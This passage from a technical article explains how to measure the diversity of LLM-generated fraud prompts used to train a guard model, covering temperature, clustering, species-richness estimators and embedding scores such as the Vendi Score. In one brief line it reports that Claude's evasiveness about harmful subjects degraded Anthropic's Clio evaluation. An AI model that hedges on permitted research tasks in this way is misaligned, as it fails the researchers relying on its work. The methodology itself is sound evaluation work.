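Generating more prompts fills in missing subtypes fairly quickly but doesn't change the proportions of each. A set of 500 prompts probably includes nearly every kind of fraud, yet a guard model trained on it would get about three examples of payroll fraud and 90 of invoice fraud. Averaging 50 prompts per rare subtype takes 7,500 prompts, 90% of them about the five common subtypes, while a generator that sampled all subtypes evenly would need 1,000.

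The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts in the same batch aren't. For batches, $p_i$ becomes the chance that a batch contains the subtype and $n$ becomes the number of batches. In the worst case, a generator asked for five diverse fraud prompts returns one for each of the five common subtypes every time. Each batch looks varied, but the other 15 subtypes never appear, however many batches the developer requests. The problem is usually milder, as with Lingo and Chhajer's exam questions, which repeated more as the batches accumulated.

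The evidence suggests that memory alone would not solve this. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, kept recurring in the 44,782 stories they collected from 20 models. Banning the known favourites caused new names to recur in their place. Springer and colleagues found that writing several stories in one conversation, with an instruction to vary them, increased variety but did not restore it to the base model's level.

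### What raising the temperature changes

Temperature is the setting developers most often change when output is repetitive. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it has assigned to the possible tokens. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

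In theory, raising the temperature reverses the sharpening that preference training causes. If a single token decided the subtype of fraud, a temperature of 1.5 would reduce the common subtypes' advantage from 27:1 to 9:1 (the middle row of the sharpening table), and the expected number of subtypes missing after 100 prompts would fall from 7.7 to 2.8. A temperature of 3 would restore the base model's mix and reduce the number missing to 0.5.

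Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely, because it applies to every token, including those where almost every option is nonsense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 sensible tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally and 100,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the nonsensical tokens together get about 15%, and at 2 they get about 69%. The text becomes incoherent long before the rare subtypes become common.

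Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this pattern in 14 real models. Most of the probability sat on a few sensible tokens, followed by a long tail that mixed sensible and nonsensical ones. Raising the temperature moved much of the probability to the nonsensical tokens in the tail. Any cut-off that removed those tokens also removed many sensible ones, and these losses multiply as the text gets longer.

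Raising the temperature should change a prompt's wording more easily than its topic, as long as the text stays readable. At most positions in a prompt, several interchangeable options, such as "help me" and "show me", have similar probabilities, so a small rise in temperature is enough to vary which one appears. The subtype often depends on one or two tokens where one option is much more probable than the others. Once the model has written "invoice", the rest of the prompt continues on that topic, so a developer who raises the temperature slightly will mostly get new wordings of invoice fraud.

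This argument is plausible but not settled. In Liu's tests, the share of factual questions with only one group of answers was 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Raising the temperature above the usual 1.0 barely changed the share, which fits the argument, but raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the share by 22 percentage points. Liu grouped answers by the word pairs they shared, so large changes in wording should have split the groups, but above 1.0 the groups mostly stayed intact. Matthews and Hamilton list temperature among the more practical proposed remedies, but warn that such remedies often fail to generalise.

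Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute the limit to the mixture of sensible and nonsensical tokens, which would affect wording as well as topic. A developer can test this by generating a few hundred fraud prompts at each of two temperatures and counting the subtypes in each set.

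## Counting subtypes with labels and clustering

A developer can count the subtypes in a set of fraud prompts in two ways. One is to write a list of subtypes beforehand and assign each prompt to one of them. The other is to run a clustering algorithm, which groups prompts with similar embeddings, and then name the groups.

### Assigning prompts to a prepared list

The developer writes a name and a short definition for each subtype, then has a classifier or language model use the list to label one prompt at a time. The list needs a "none of these" entry, because a model that must choose among 20 subtypes will put a prompt that belongs to a 21st under the closest of the 20. If many prompts get the "none of these" label, a person should read them and extend the list.

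Labeling prompts against a prepared list of subtypes can show that a listed subtype has no prompts, while clustering can't, because a subtype with no prompts has no embeddings to group. If the list's writer forgot pension fraud and the generator produced no prompts about it, neither method will reveal the gap.

Labelling errors can also hide collapse. Suppose the labelling model gets 5% of 1,000 prompts wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other 19 subtypes. An empty subtype would then appear to hold two or three prompts. Real errors probably fall mostly on neighbouring subtypes, so a dozen invoice prompts might be mislabelled as payroll fraud while other subtypes get none. A person can read every prompt in the smallest subtypes, since there are few, and then check a random sample of the rest.

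### Grouping prompts with k-means

K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, requires the developer to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. scikit-learn's *2.3. Clustering*, the clustering guide for a widely used Python library, describes how it works. The algorithm picks k starting points, called centroids, often from the data itself. It then assigns each item to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average position of its items, and repeats these two steps until the centroids move less than a set tolerance.

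The three invented embeddings used earlier to explain cosine similarity were a fake invoice request at (4, 3, 0), a rewording of it at (3, 4, 0), and a fake charity appeal at (0, 3, 4). If k is 2 and the starting centroids are the original invoice prompt and the charity prompt, the reworded prompt joins the invoice prompt, because its squared distance is 2 from the invoice prompt and 26 from the charity prompt. Their centroid moves to (3.5, 3.5, 0), and the next pass changes nothing. If k is 3, each prompt has its own cluster, and a developer who counted clusters would report three subtypes.

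The result also depends on the starting points, because the algorithm can settle on an arrangement that no single step improves but that isn't the best one. The usual remedy is to run it several times and keep the run with the smallest total squared distance between items and their centroids. The k-means++ option also helps by spreading the starting points apart.

K-means handles skewed data poorly because it minimises total squared distance. Suppose that splitting 180 invoice prompts into two clusters lowers their average squared distance from 0.30 to 0.27, which reduces the total by 5.4. Giving six payroll prompts their own cluster lowers their average from 0.8 to 0.3, which reduces the total by only 3.0. The k-means objective therefore favours splitting the invoice prompts, even though the two resulting clusters differ only in wording. With k set to 20, a collapsed set could produce 20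 fairly even clusters, several of them about invoices. The developer has to name the clusters and merge those that describe the same subtype before counting.

### Grouping prompts with HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It finds regions where items lie close together and leaves the remaining items unassigned, labelled "noise". *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) explains the distance calculation and the tree on which the method rests. Applied to prompts, the steps are:

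1. For each prompt, find the core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. It is small in a crowded region and large in an empty one.
2. For each pair of prompts, take the largest of three numbers: the two core distances and the distance between the prompts. Two invoice prompts 0.1 apart, each with a core distance of 0.15, count as 0.15 apart. An isolated prompt with a core distance of 0.6 counts as at least 0.6 from everything.
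3. Connect all the prompts into a single tree with the smallest possible total length.
4. Remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller groups. If a break separates fewer prompts than the minimum cluster size, those prompts become noise.
5. Keep the groups that survive longest as the links disappear.

The parameters have these names in the Python versions:

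| Parameter | What it controls | Effect of raising it or switching it on |
|---|---|---|
| min_cluster_size | The smallest group that counts as a cluster | Small clusters disappear |
| min_samples | The neighbour (m) that sets the core distance | More prompts become noise |
| cluster_selection_epsilon | The distance below which clusters stop splitting | Tiny neighbouring clusters merge |
| alpha | A fine adjustment to how cautiously the algorithm forms clusters | Clustering becomes slightly more cautious |
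| cluster_selection_method | Whether to keep the most stable groups ("eom") or the smallest ones ("leaf") | "Leaf" usually gives more and finer clusters |
| allow_single_cluster | Whether the whole set may be one cluster | One cluster becomes a possible result |

The minimum cluster size usually matters most. scikit-learn's reference page *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN* lists a default of 5 for one version. With that minimum, about 12 of the 15 rare kinds of fraud in the running example would have enough prompts to form a cluster in a set of 1,000. With a minimum of 15, almost none would have enough.

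The min_samples setting can also hide clusters, because it takes the same value as the minimum size unless the user sets it separately. In an example from the documentation for hdbscan, another Python implementation, doubling the minimum size to 60 raises min_samples too and leaves only two clusters, even though other groups seem to have more than 60 members. A developer looking for small subtypes should therefore keep min_samples low.

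The last parameter in the table matters when collapse is severe. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, used HDBSCAN as a comparison to k-means partly because it can return one cluster or none. But scikit-learn's version doesn't allow a single cluster by default. If every fraud prompt were about invoices, the default would split them into several clusters or label them all as noise.

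### Clustering by subject instead of wording

An embedding of a whole prompt reflects both its subject and its style, so counting clusters of these embeddings would measure phrasing, or a mixture of phrasing and subject. For example, requests for twenty kinds of fraud may form one cluster if they all use the same stock sentence, and requests about invoices may form two if some are curt and others rambling.

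*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way around this. Clio is Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations with its assistant, Claude, without staff reading them. A language model first summarises each conversation in answer to a question. Clio then embeds the summary instead of the conversation, so the question determines whether conversations are grouped by topic or by the user's prompting style. A developer could group the same fraud prompts both ways to measure subtype collapse and phrasing collapse separately. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, of which $45 was for summarising.

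Clio then applies k-means, sometimes with thousands of clusters, and a model writes a title for each cluster from a sample of its summaries. Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though kinds of conversation blend into one another. If kinds of fraud blend in the same way, cluster boundaries are partly arbitrary, and people need to check that they separate requests a guard model should treat differently.

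### From counts to a diagnosis

With a count for each subtype, the developer can calculate the share of the largest subtype and the number of empty ones. Shannon entropy combines all the shares into one figure:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

In the running example, the five common subtypes, at 18% each, together contribute 1.543 to the entropy. The 15 rare ones together contribute 0.501, so the entropy is 2.04. Raising e to that power gives the effective number of subtypes, about 7.7. An even spread over 20 subtypes has an entropy of 3.00 and an effective number of 20.

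Entropy alone makes the collapse look mild, since 2.04 is 68% of the maximum entropy, while the effective number of subtypes, 7.7, is only 39% of its maximum. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) prefer the exponential of entropy for this reason in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which compares the range of factual claims that 27 language models made. A model with twice the effective number of claims is, in effect, twice as diverse. Entropy is logarithmic, so a model with twice the entropy is not twice as diverse.

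No single figure is enough, as this comparison of three invented sets of 1,000 prompts shows:

| Mix | Largest share | Empty subtypes | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 20 subtypes | 5% | 0 | 3.00 | 20 |
| Five at 18%, 15 sharing 10% | 18% | 0 | 2.04 | 7.7 |
| Five at 18%, seven sharing 10%, eight absent | 18% | 8 | 1.97 | 7.2 |

Losing eight kinds of fraud entirely lowers the effective number of subtypes only from 7.7 to 7.2, because those eight had very few prompts to begin with. Only a count of empty subtypes shows the loss clearly, and that count requires a list of subtypes prepared in advance.

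The effective numbers 7.7 and 6.1 describe the same mix. Both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. Order 1, the exponential of entropy, gives 7.7, and order 2, calculated earlier from the collision probability, gives 6.1. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes the two extremes. Order 0 counts every type present equally, which gives 20 here, and order infinity is one divided by the largest share, which gives 5.6. A developer who sets a threshold for collapse therefore needs to specify the order.

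Small samples also lower the effective number of subtypes. Suppose a sample of 100 prompts has 19 from one common subtype, 18 from each of four other common subtypes, two from each of two rare subtypes and one from each of five others. Only 12 subtypes appear, and the effective number is 6.9. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in entropy calculated from small samples of models' answers.

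Equally large samples don't make subtype counts comparable between generators, because a more varied generator has more rare subtypes left to find. Wright and colleagues estimate each sample's coverage, the share of the generator's output that belongs to types already seen. They then discard items at random until every sample has the same coverage as the least complete one.

### How far the settings move the count

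HDBSCAN leaves some prompts unassigned as noise, so the analyst has to choose how to count them. With a minimum cluster size of 15, it would find the five common kinds of fraud in the running example and leave about 100 prompts unassigned. Dropping those prompts gives an effective number of 5.0, treating them as one miscellaneous subtype gives 5.9, and treating each as its own subtype gives 9.3. The correct figure is 7.7, but nothing in the clusters shows which choice comes closest to it.

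Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, tested how much the number of clusters depends on the settings. They collected 73 websites that students had built with AI tools for different businesses, embedded images of the homepages and tried 60 combinations of settings for HDBSCAN and for UMAP, which compresses embeddings before clustering. The number of clusters ranged from 3 to 12, with a median of 7. They reported a version with six clusters and treated each of the nine unassigned sites as its own cluster. The effective number of clusters was 8.0 when calculated from entropy and 6.0 from the collision probability, while the Vendi Score, which doesn't require clustering, was 12.0. Seventy-three items is a small set for HDBSCAN, and results might be steadier with a few thousand prompts. But in a comparison of remedies for mode collapse, changing the minimum cluster size reversed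 the ranking of the methods.

Reporting results for a range of settings is better than reporting them for one. *Clustering without clusters* varied the minimum cluster size from 0.25% to 12% of the data and recorded the number of clusters and the share of noise each time. For 1,000 prompts, that range would be about 3 to 120. If the number of clusters stays about the same over much of the range, the groups are probably distinct. If it changes with every setting, the developer should rely more on labels from a prepared list.

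### Estimating the subtypes that never appeared

Ecologists also estimate how many species a survey has missed, and researchers have borrowed their methods for language models. The Good-Turing estimator estimates the missing mass, the chance that the next item is of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. In the sample of 100 prompts above, five kinds of fraud appear once, so the estimate is 5%. The true value is 5.3%, because eight subtypes are missing and each has a probability of 0.67%.

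Chao1 estimates the total number of kinds. With $S$ kinds observed, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ of them twice, a common form is

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1(f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)}$$

For this sample, the Chao1 estimate is 12 + 20/6, or about 15.3, while the true total is 20. The shortfall is normal, because Chao1 estimates the minimum total. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses Chao1 to estimate unseen musical material, notes that the resulting coverage estimate is therefore a maximum.

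McCabe and colleagues describe a simpler method that divides the observed count by the Good-Turing coverage. Here it gives 12 / 0.95, or 12.6. This estimate is even lower because the method effectively assumes unseen subtypes are as common as seen ones.

These estimators fail when the generator gives some subtypes almost no probability. In the last row of the table, suppose that each absent subtype has a probability of one in 100,000. After 1,000 prompts, the seven less common subtypes have about 14 prompts each. Because none of the 12 observed subtypes appears only once, Good-Turing gives a missing mass of zero and Chao1 gives a total of 12. Both estimates are nearly right about what the generator will write next, but they miss the eight kinds of fraud it almost never mentions.

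Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much the estimated number of kinds depends on the model generating the samples. They had models propose instructions that might improve a prompt, then used Chao1 to estimate how many distinct instructions existed. For a question-answering test, the estimate was 337 when a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the proposals and 1,061 when a frontier model did. The lower estimate ranged from 159 to 498 depending on which sampling run was left out, partly because items from the same run aren't independent. The estimates also depended on how closely two instructions had to match to count as the same kind. Strict matching counted nearly every instruction as new, so the total seemed unlimited, while looser matching gave finite totals from the same data.

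These estimators can still help a developer decide whether more calls to the same generator are worthwhile.

### Testing the count on a known mix

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote the broad categories by hand, then used a helpful-only version of Claude to write subcategories and several prompts for each, randomly varying length, tone and language. Claude continued each prompt into a conversation. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories and 19,488 concerning ones in 18 categories, including drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures.

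Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the true list, and it assigned each cluster to one category. The assigned category matched the original for 94% of the ordinary conversations, compared with 5% for guessing, and for 84% of the concerning ones. The researchers attribute the gap partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which affected both the analysis and the test conversations. They also reviewed clusters of real conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and found that 96% of the titles were accurate. The most common fault was a title too vague about the kind of harm. For example, "financial deception" could cover both romance scams and payroll fraud.

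Supplying the true list made the test easier, because Clio had to match clusters to categories but didn't have to discover them. In a run without the list, most groupings were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics went into a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The categories were also broad and averaged about 1,000 conversations each. Kinds of fraud are more similar to each other, and a collapsed generator might supply only six examples of one kind.

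A developer can run a harder version of this test with two sets of fraud prompts that people have already sorted by subtype, one with the skewed mix from the running example and one that covers all 20 subtypes evenly. A reliable pipeline should return effective numbers near 7.7 for the skewed set and 20 for the even one. If it returns 5 for the skewed set, it is losing the rare subtypes. If it returns 12, it is probably splitting common ones by wording. If both sets give about the same figure, the pipeline can't detect mode collapse.

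## Scoring diversity with embeddings

Counting subtypes requires either a prepared list or a clustering algorithm whose settings affect the count. Embedding scores need neither because they summarize the similarities among all the prompts in a set as one number, without identifying subtypes.

### Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score

Mean pairwise distance is the most common of these scores. The distance $d_{ij}$ between prompts $i$ and $j$ is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the score is the average distance over all pairs in a set of $n$ prompts:

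$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

The three invented prompts used to explain cosine similarity have pairwise similarities of 0.96, 0.36 and 0.48, so their distances are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.52, and the mean distance is 0.40.

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that behaves like an effective number of subtypes without needing any subtypes. It takes four steps:

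1. Write the similarity of every pair of prompts in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal because each prompt is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry by $n$.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. For this matrix the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares.
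4. Take the Shannon entropy of those shares and raise e to that power:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose a set has six prompts, two about invoice fraud, two about romance scams and two about fake charities. The prompts in each pair are identical, with a similarity of 1, and prompts from different pairs have a similarity of 0. After division by 6, each row of the similarity matrix has two entries of 1/6 and four zeros. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with 1s for the two invoice prompts and 0s elsewhere gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 in the invoice positions and 0 elsewhere. This is the same vector scaled by 1/3, so 1/3 is an eigenvalue. The other two pairs each give the same eigenvalue, and the remaining three eigenvalues are zero. The entropy is therefore ln 3, and the Vendi Score is 3, which matches the number of distinct prompts.

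Mean pairwise distance for the same set is 0.8, because 12 of the 15 pairs have a distance of 1 and the other three have a distance of 0. That number has no obvious meaning, and it responds less and less as the set becomes more varied, as Friedman and Dieng point out. For large sets of equal, unrelated groups, the two scores are:

| Groups | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
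| 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 40 |

If the groups are unequal in size, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares. The fraud output in the running example, with five subtypes at 18% each and the other 15 sharing the remaining 10%, would score 7.7, the same as the effective number from labels. This holds only if prompts within a subtype are identical and different subtypes have nothing in common.

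### Prompts from one category all resemble each other

Any two fraud prompts are related, because both mention money and deception, both ask an assistant for help, and a generator probably wrote both in the same register. Suppose that prompts within each of the 20 subtypes are still identical, but that any two prompts from different subtypes have a similarity of 0.7. With an even mix, the eigenvalue for what all the prompts share is 0.7 + 0.3/20, or 0.715, and the other 19 are 0.3/20, or 0.015 each. The Vendi Score falls from 20 to 4.2, although the set covers as many kinds of fraud as before.

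| Score | Even mix of 20 subtypes | Collapsed mix from the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number from labels | 20 | 7.7 |
| Vendi Score, subtypes unrelated | 20 | 7.7 |
| Vendi Score, similarity of 0.7 between subtypes | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Mean pairwise distance, similarity of 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both scores still rank the mixes correctly. But a developer who read a score of 4.2 as "about four kinds of fraud" would be badly wrong, and one who saw mean pairwise distance fall from 0.29 to 0.25 might not notice a problem.

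Differences in wording cause the opposite error, because each one adds a little to the score even when the prompts all cover one subtype. Suppose a set has 1,000 differently worded prompts, all about invoice fraud, with a similarity of 0.85 between any two. If each rewording differs from the rest in its own direction, the Vendi Score is 4.3, slightly more than the 4.2 for 20 kinds of fraud in identical wording. Real rewordings vary in fewer directions, so the actual score would be lower, but a developer couldn't tell from the score alone which of the two sets they have.

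One way to remove the shared part is to subtract the average embedding from every embedding before finding the eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) does this when calculating effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the centred data. In the example, centring gives 19 for the even mix and 7.1 for the collapsed one, close to the counts from labels.

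The drawback is that a centred score ignores how tightly the prompts cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models. Each model's metaphors about time were more alike than its metaphors on any other topic, with an average similarity of 0.85. Yet time was the second most diverse topic by centred effective rank. About four in five answers compared time to a river, and the small differences between answers pointed in many directions. A set of fraud prompts with one stock scheme and many small variations could get a misleadingly high score for the same reason.

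### Testing 21 scores on known mixes

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to find out which scores respond correctly when a set's diversity changes in a known way. They collected 21 scores from natural language processing and other fields, and sorted them by how each turns embeddings into a number:

| Family | Scores | What they use | Best score on real text (average correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
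| Distance-based | 8 | Distances between pairs | Chamfer Distance, the average distance to the nearest neighbour (0.82) |
| Geometry-based | 6 | The volume or spread of the embeddings | Cluster Inertia, the total squared distance to k-means centroids (0.85) |
| Distribution-based | 5 | How evenly the data fills the space | Vendi Score (0.77) |
| Graph-based | 2 | A network linking every pair | Graph Entropy (0.88) |

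Every dataset had 10,000 items, and the researchers changed one property at a time over five levels. For variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50 while keeping them in 10 broader groups. For balance, they kept 50 categories and moved from equal shares to one category holding half the items and the next four together holding 30%. For disparity, they spread 50 categories over 10 groups, then 20, and so on up to 50. They repeated each sequence with five random seeds and used a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order, to measure how well each score ordered the five datasets.

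They ran the whole test on both simulated points and Wikipedia sentences. The simulated points had no text behind them, so their true structure was known exactly. The Wikipedia sentences used article topics as categories and broader subject areas as groups, and were embedded with the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In a hand check of 750 sentences, 17.9% didn't match their topic label. The error rate showed no significant trend across the levels, so it shouldn't have favoured one end of a sequence.

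On the simulated points, six scores averaged at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between seeds, but none did on Wikipedia text. Disparity was the hardest property on both kinds of data. The log-determinant, a score based on volume, fell from a perfect 1.00 on disparity in the simulation to 0.24 on text. No score responded to only one property, so none can show whether a set of fraud prompts has too few subtypes or just uneven shares of them.

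Mean pairwise distance was among the six that passed on the simulated points, but its average correlation roughly halved on real text, and Su and colleagues recommend against using it. Their results don't explain the failure, but the formula and the design of the test suggest a reason. In the variety test, 90% of pairs always come from different broad groups, so adding categories inside those groups can change the distances in only the other 10%. The average also depends on where the new categories lie. If a new topic is close to several existing ones, the mean can fall even though the set covers more. Schaeffer and colleagues explain more generally that, with cosine distance, the mean over pairs measures a set's total spread, not how many directions it spreads in.

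Graph Entropy also starts from distances between pairs. For each prompt, it divides the distance to every other prompt by the sum of that prompt's distances, so that they become shares, and takes the entropy of those shares. It then adds up the results for all the prompts:

$$\text{GE} = -\sum_i \sum_j f_{ij} \ln f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}$$

In the three-prompt example, prompt A (a fake invoice) is at distance 0.04 from B, its rewording, and 0.64 from C, the charity prompt. B therefore accounts for 6% of A's total distance to the other prompts and C for 94%, which gives A an entropy of 0.22. B is also much closer to A than to C, and its entropy is 0.26. C is almost equally far from A and B, so its entropy is 0.69. The three entropies add up to 1.17, compared with a maximum of 2.08 for three equally distant prompts. Near-duplicates lower the entropy because each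 accounts for very little of the other's total distance.

The division is probably why Graph Entropy did best. It cancels the overall level of similarity, which varies with the embedding model and the subject, and keeps only the relative distances between prompts. If every distance between fraud prompts shrank to 30% of its value because they share a subject, the score wouldn't change.

For the same reason, Graph Entropy can't detect a set of prompts that are all close together. A thousand prompts that were all 0.01 apart would get the maximum score. The score also has no natural unit. For 1,000 prompts under the same assumptions as before, the average entropy per prompt is 6.86 for the even mix of 20 subtypes and 6.73 for the collapsed one, a gap of less than 2%. EmbDivBench tested only whether a score put datasets in the right order, so its results don't show whether a developer would notice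 a gap that small.

The result also depends on the embedding model. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity was 0.80 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but 0.50 with a larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Averaged over three models, it was 0.61, against 0.70 for MST Dispersion, another graph-based score, which measures the length of the shortest network of links that connects every item. Su and colleagues therefore recommend MST Dispersion for disparity, Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion for variety, and Graph Entropy for balance or for a single overall score. The Vendi Score is their second choice overall, partly because it takes much less computation.

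These results come from encyclopaedia sentences on up to 50 subjects as different as anthropology and materials science. Kinds of fraud are much more alike, and nobody has shown that the ranking would hold for them.

### Choosing what to compare a score with

Suppose a developer finds that a generator's fraud prompts have an average similarity of 0.8. Whether that is high depends on how similar other fraud prompts are to each other, and a dispute over a well-known study shows how much this comparison matters.

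*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request to write a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. For 79% of the model-request pairs that the paper reports in detail, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, though the paper notes that this range only shows the scale and isn't a matched baseline.

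Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence, partly using answers that the original team shared from 43 of the models. They argue that the low figure for unrelated answers shows very little, because any coherent writer who stays on the subject would exceed it. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format.

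Their stricter comparison uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified the ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they clustered the answers by their embeddings, which is slightly circular because the similarities are computed from the same embeddings. For 15 requests, they had a language model read 100 answers to each request and label the main idea of each answer.

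| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | — | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (model's labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | — | 81% | 61% |

Pairs with different ideas already reach about 0.7, so most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 comes from answering the same request. There is still a real effect, because the original pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The 61% figure comes from runs with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that the figures under ordinary settings were at least as high.

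The stricter comparison uses only answers from models, so if models share habits of phrasing on a given topic, those habits raise the baseline and hide some of the convergence. Human answers would settle whether this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most of them were machine-written.

Labels gave a clearer result than similarity did. A language model that read only the text found a river in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and in 90.2% of the original team's 2,150, so the answers were concentrated on one idea. An average similarity of 0.8 can't show this, because a set with one dominant idea and a few rare ones can have the same average as a set of mild rewordings of a single idea.

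A generator's fraud prompts should be compared with fraud prompts that people wrote. Random chatbot messages or Wikipedia sentences would be a weak baseline, because any generator that stayed on topic would look collapsed beside them. If a generator's prompts have an average similarity of 0.62 and human fraud prompts average 0.58, the generator is only slightly narrower than people are. If the human prompts average 0.40, a generator with the same 0.62 is much narrower.

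The human-written and model-written sets should have the same size and language and go through the same embedding model. People also vary more in length, spelling and tone than models do, which would make the human set look more diverse even if it covered the same few schemes. To compare subtypes, a developer can reduce this problem by embedding summaries of the prompts, as Clio does with conversations. Sorting the human prompts by subtype then also gives the stricter baseline, the similarity between prompts about different kinds of fraud.

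Human prompts are an imperfect reference because people paid to provoke a model may settle on a few favourite schemes, and workers hired now may have a chatbot write the prompts. Collections from before chatbots became common avoid the second problem but miss newer kinds of fraud. A developer can guard against a narrow reference by building a second one with equal numbers of human prompts from each subtype, and reporting the generator's score against both.

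### Sample size, kernel and embedding model

The Vendi Score rises with the number of prompts, even when the generator doesn't change. For the invoice prompts with a similarity of 0.85, a set of 100 would score 3.0 and a set of 1,000 would score 4.3. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) studied how many items the score needs before it settles. With cosine similarity, the number of items is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the embedding. On a standard collection of photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost stopped changing at 5,000 images. At that ratio, a model with 384-dimensional embeddings would need about 2,500 prompts, though text may behave differently from photographs. Few developers have 2,500 human-written fraud prompts.

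Graph Entropy also grows with the size of the set, because it adds up a term for every prompt and each term itself grows with the set. Mean pairwise distance doesn't grow this way, which is its one clear advantage. For the other scores, a developer can draw many random samples of the same size from the generated and human sets and compare the average scores. If the human set has only 300 prompts, every sample of generated prompts should have 300 too.

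A kernel is the rule that turns two embeddings into a similarity, and it can change the Vendi Score more than the prompts do. Cosine similarity is one kernel. Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with the squared straight-line distance between two embeddings at a rate that a bandwidth setting, σ, controls:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

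For the even mix of 20 kinds of fraud, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between subtypes, the Vendi Score is 3.6 at σ = 1 and 19.8 at σ = 0.3. The second score is very close to the true count of 20, but the smaller σ also exaggerates small differences, so the 1,000 rewordings of a single invoice prompt would score more than 400.

Ospanov and Farnia found that the Gaussian kernel also needs more data. On the photographs, with σ at 30, the score was still climbing quickly at 20,000 images, and larger sets took too much computation. They propose keeping only a fixed number of the largest eigenvalues and spreading the sum of the rest evenly over them, which makes the score level off as the sample grows. An older variant, Rényi Kernel Entropy, levels off with any kernel. It uses the collision form of the effective number instead of the entropy form, so it equals 1 divided by the average squared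 similarity over all pairs, including each item with itself. But it gives less weight to rare directions. For the two fraud mixes with a similarity of 0.7 between subtypes, it gives 1.9 and 1.7, a smaller gap than the Vendi Score's 4.2 and 2.9.

A developer should therefore fix the kernel and bandwidth before seeing any scores, and use the same ones for the generated and human prompts.

The embedding model matters even more, because no formula can recover a distinction that the embeddings leave out. When Su and colleagues embedded the Wikipedia sentences with a model designed to represent writing style, the scores no longer followed changes in subject. Results also varied among models designed to represent meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With E5, another large model, it was strong on balance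 and weak on variety.

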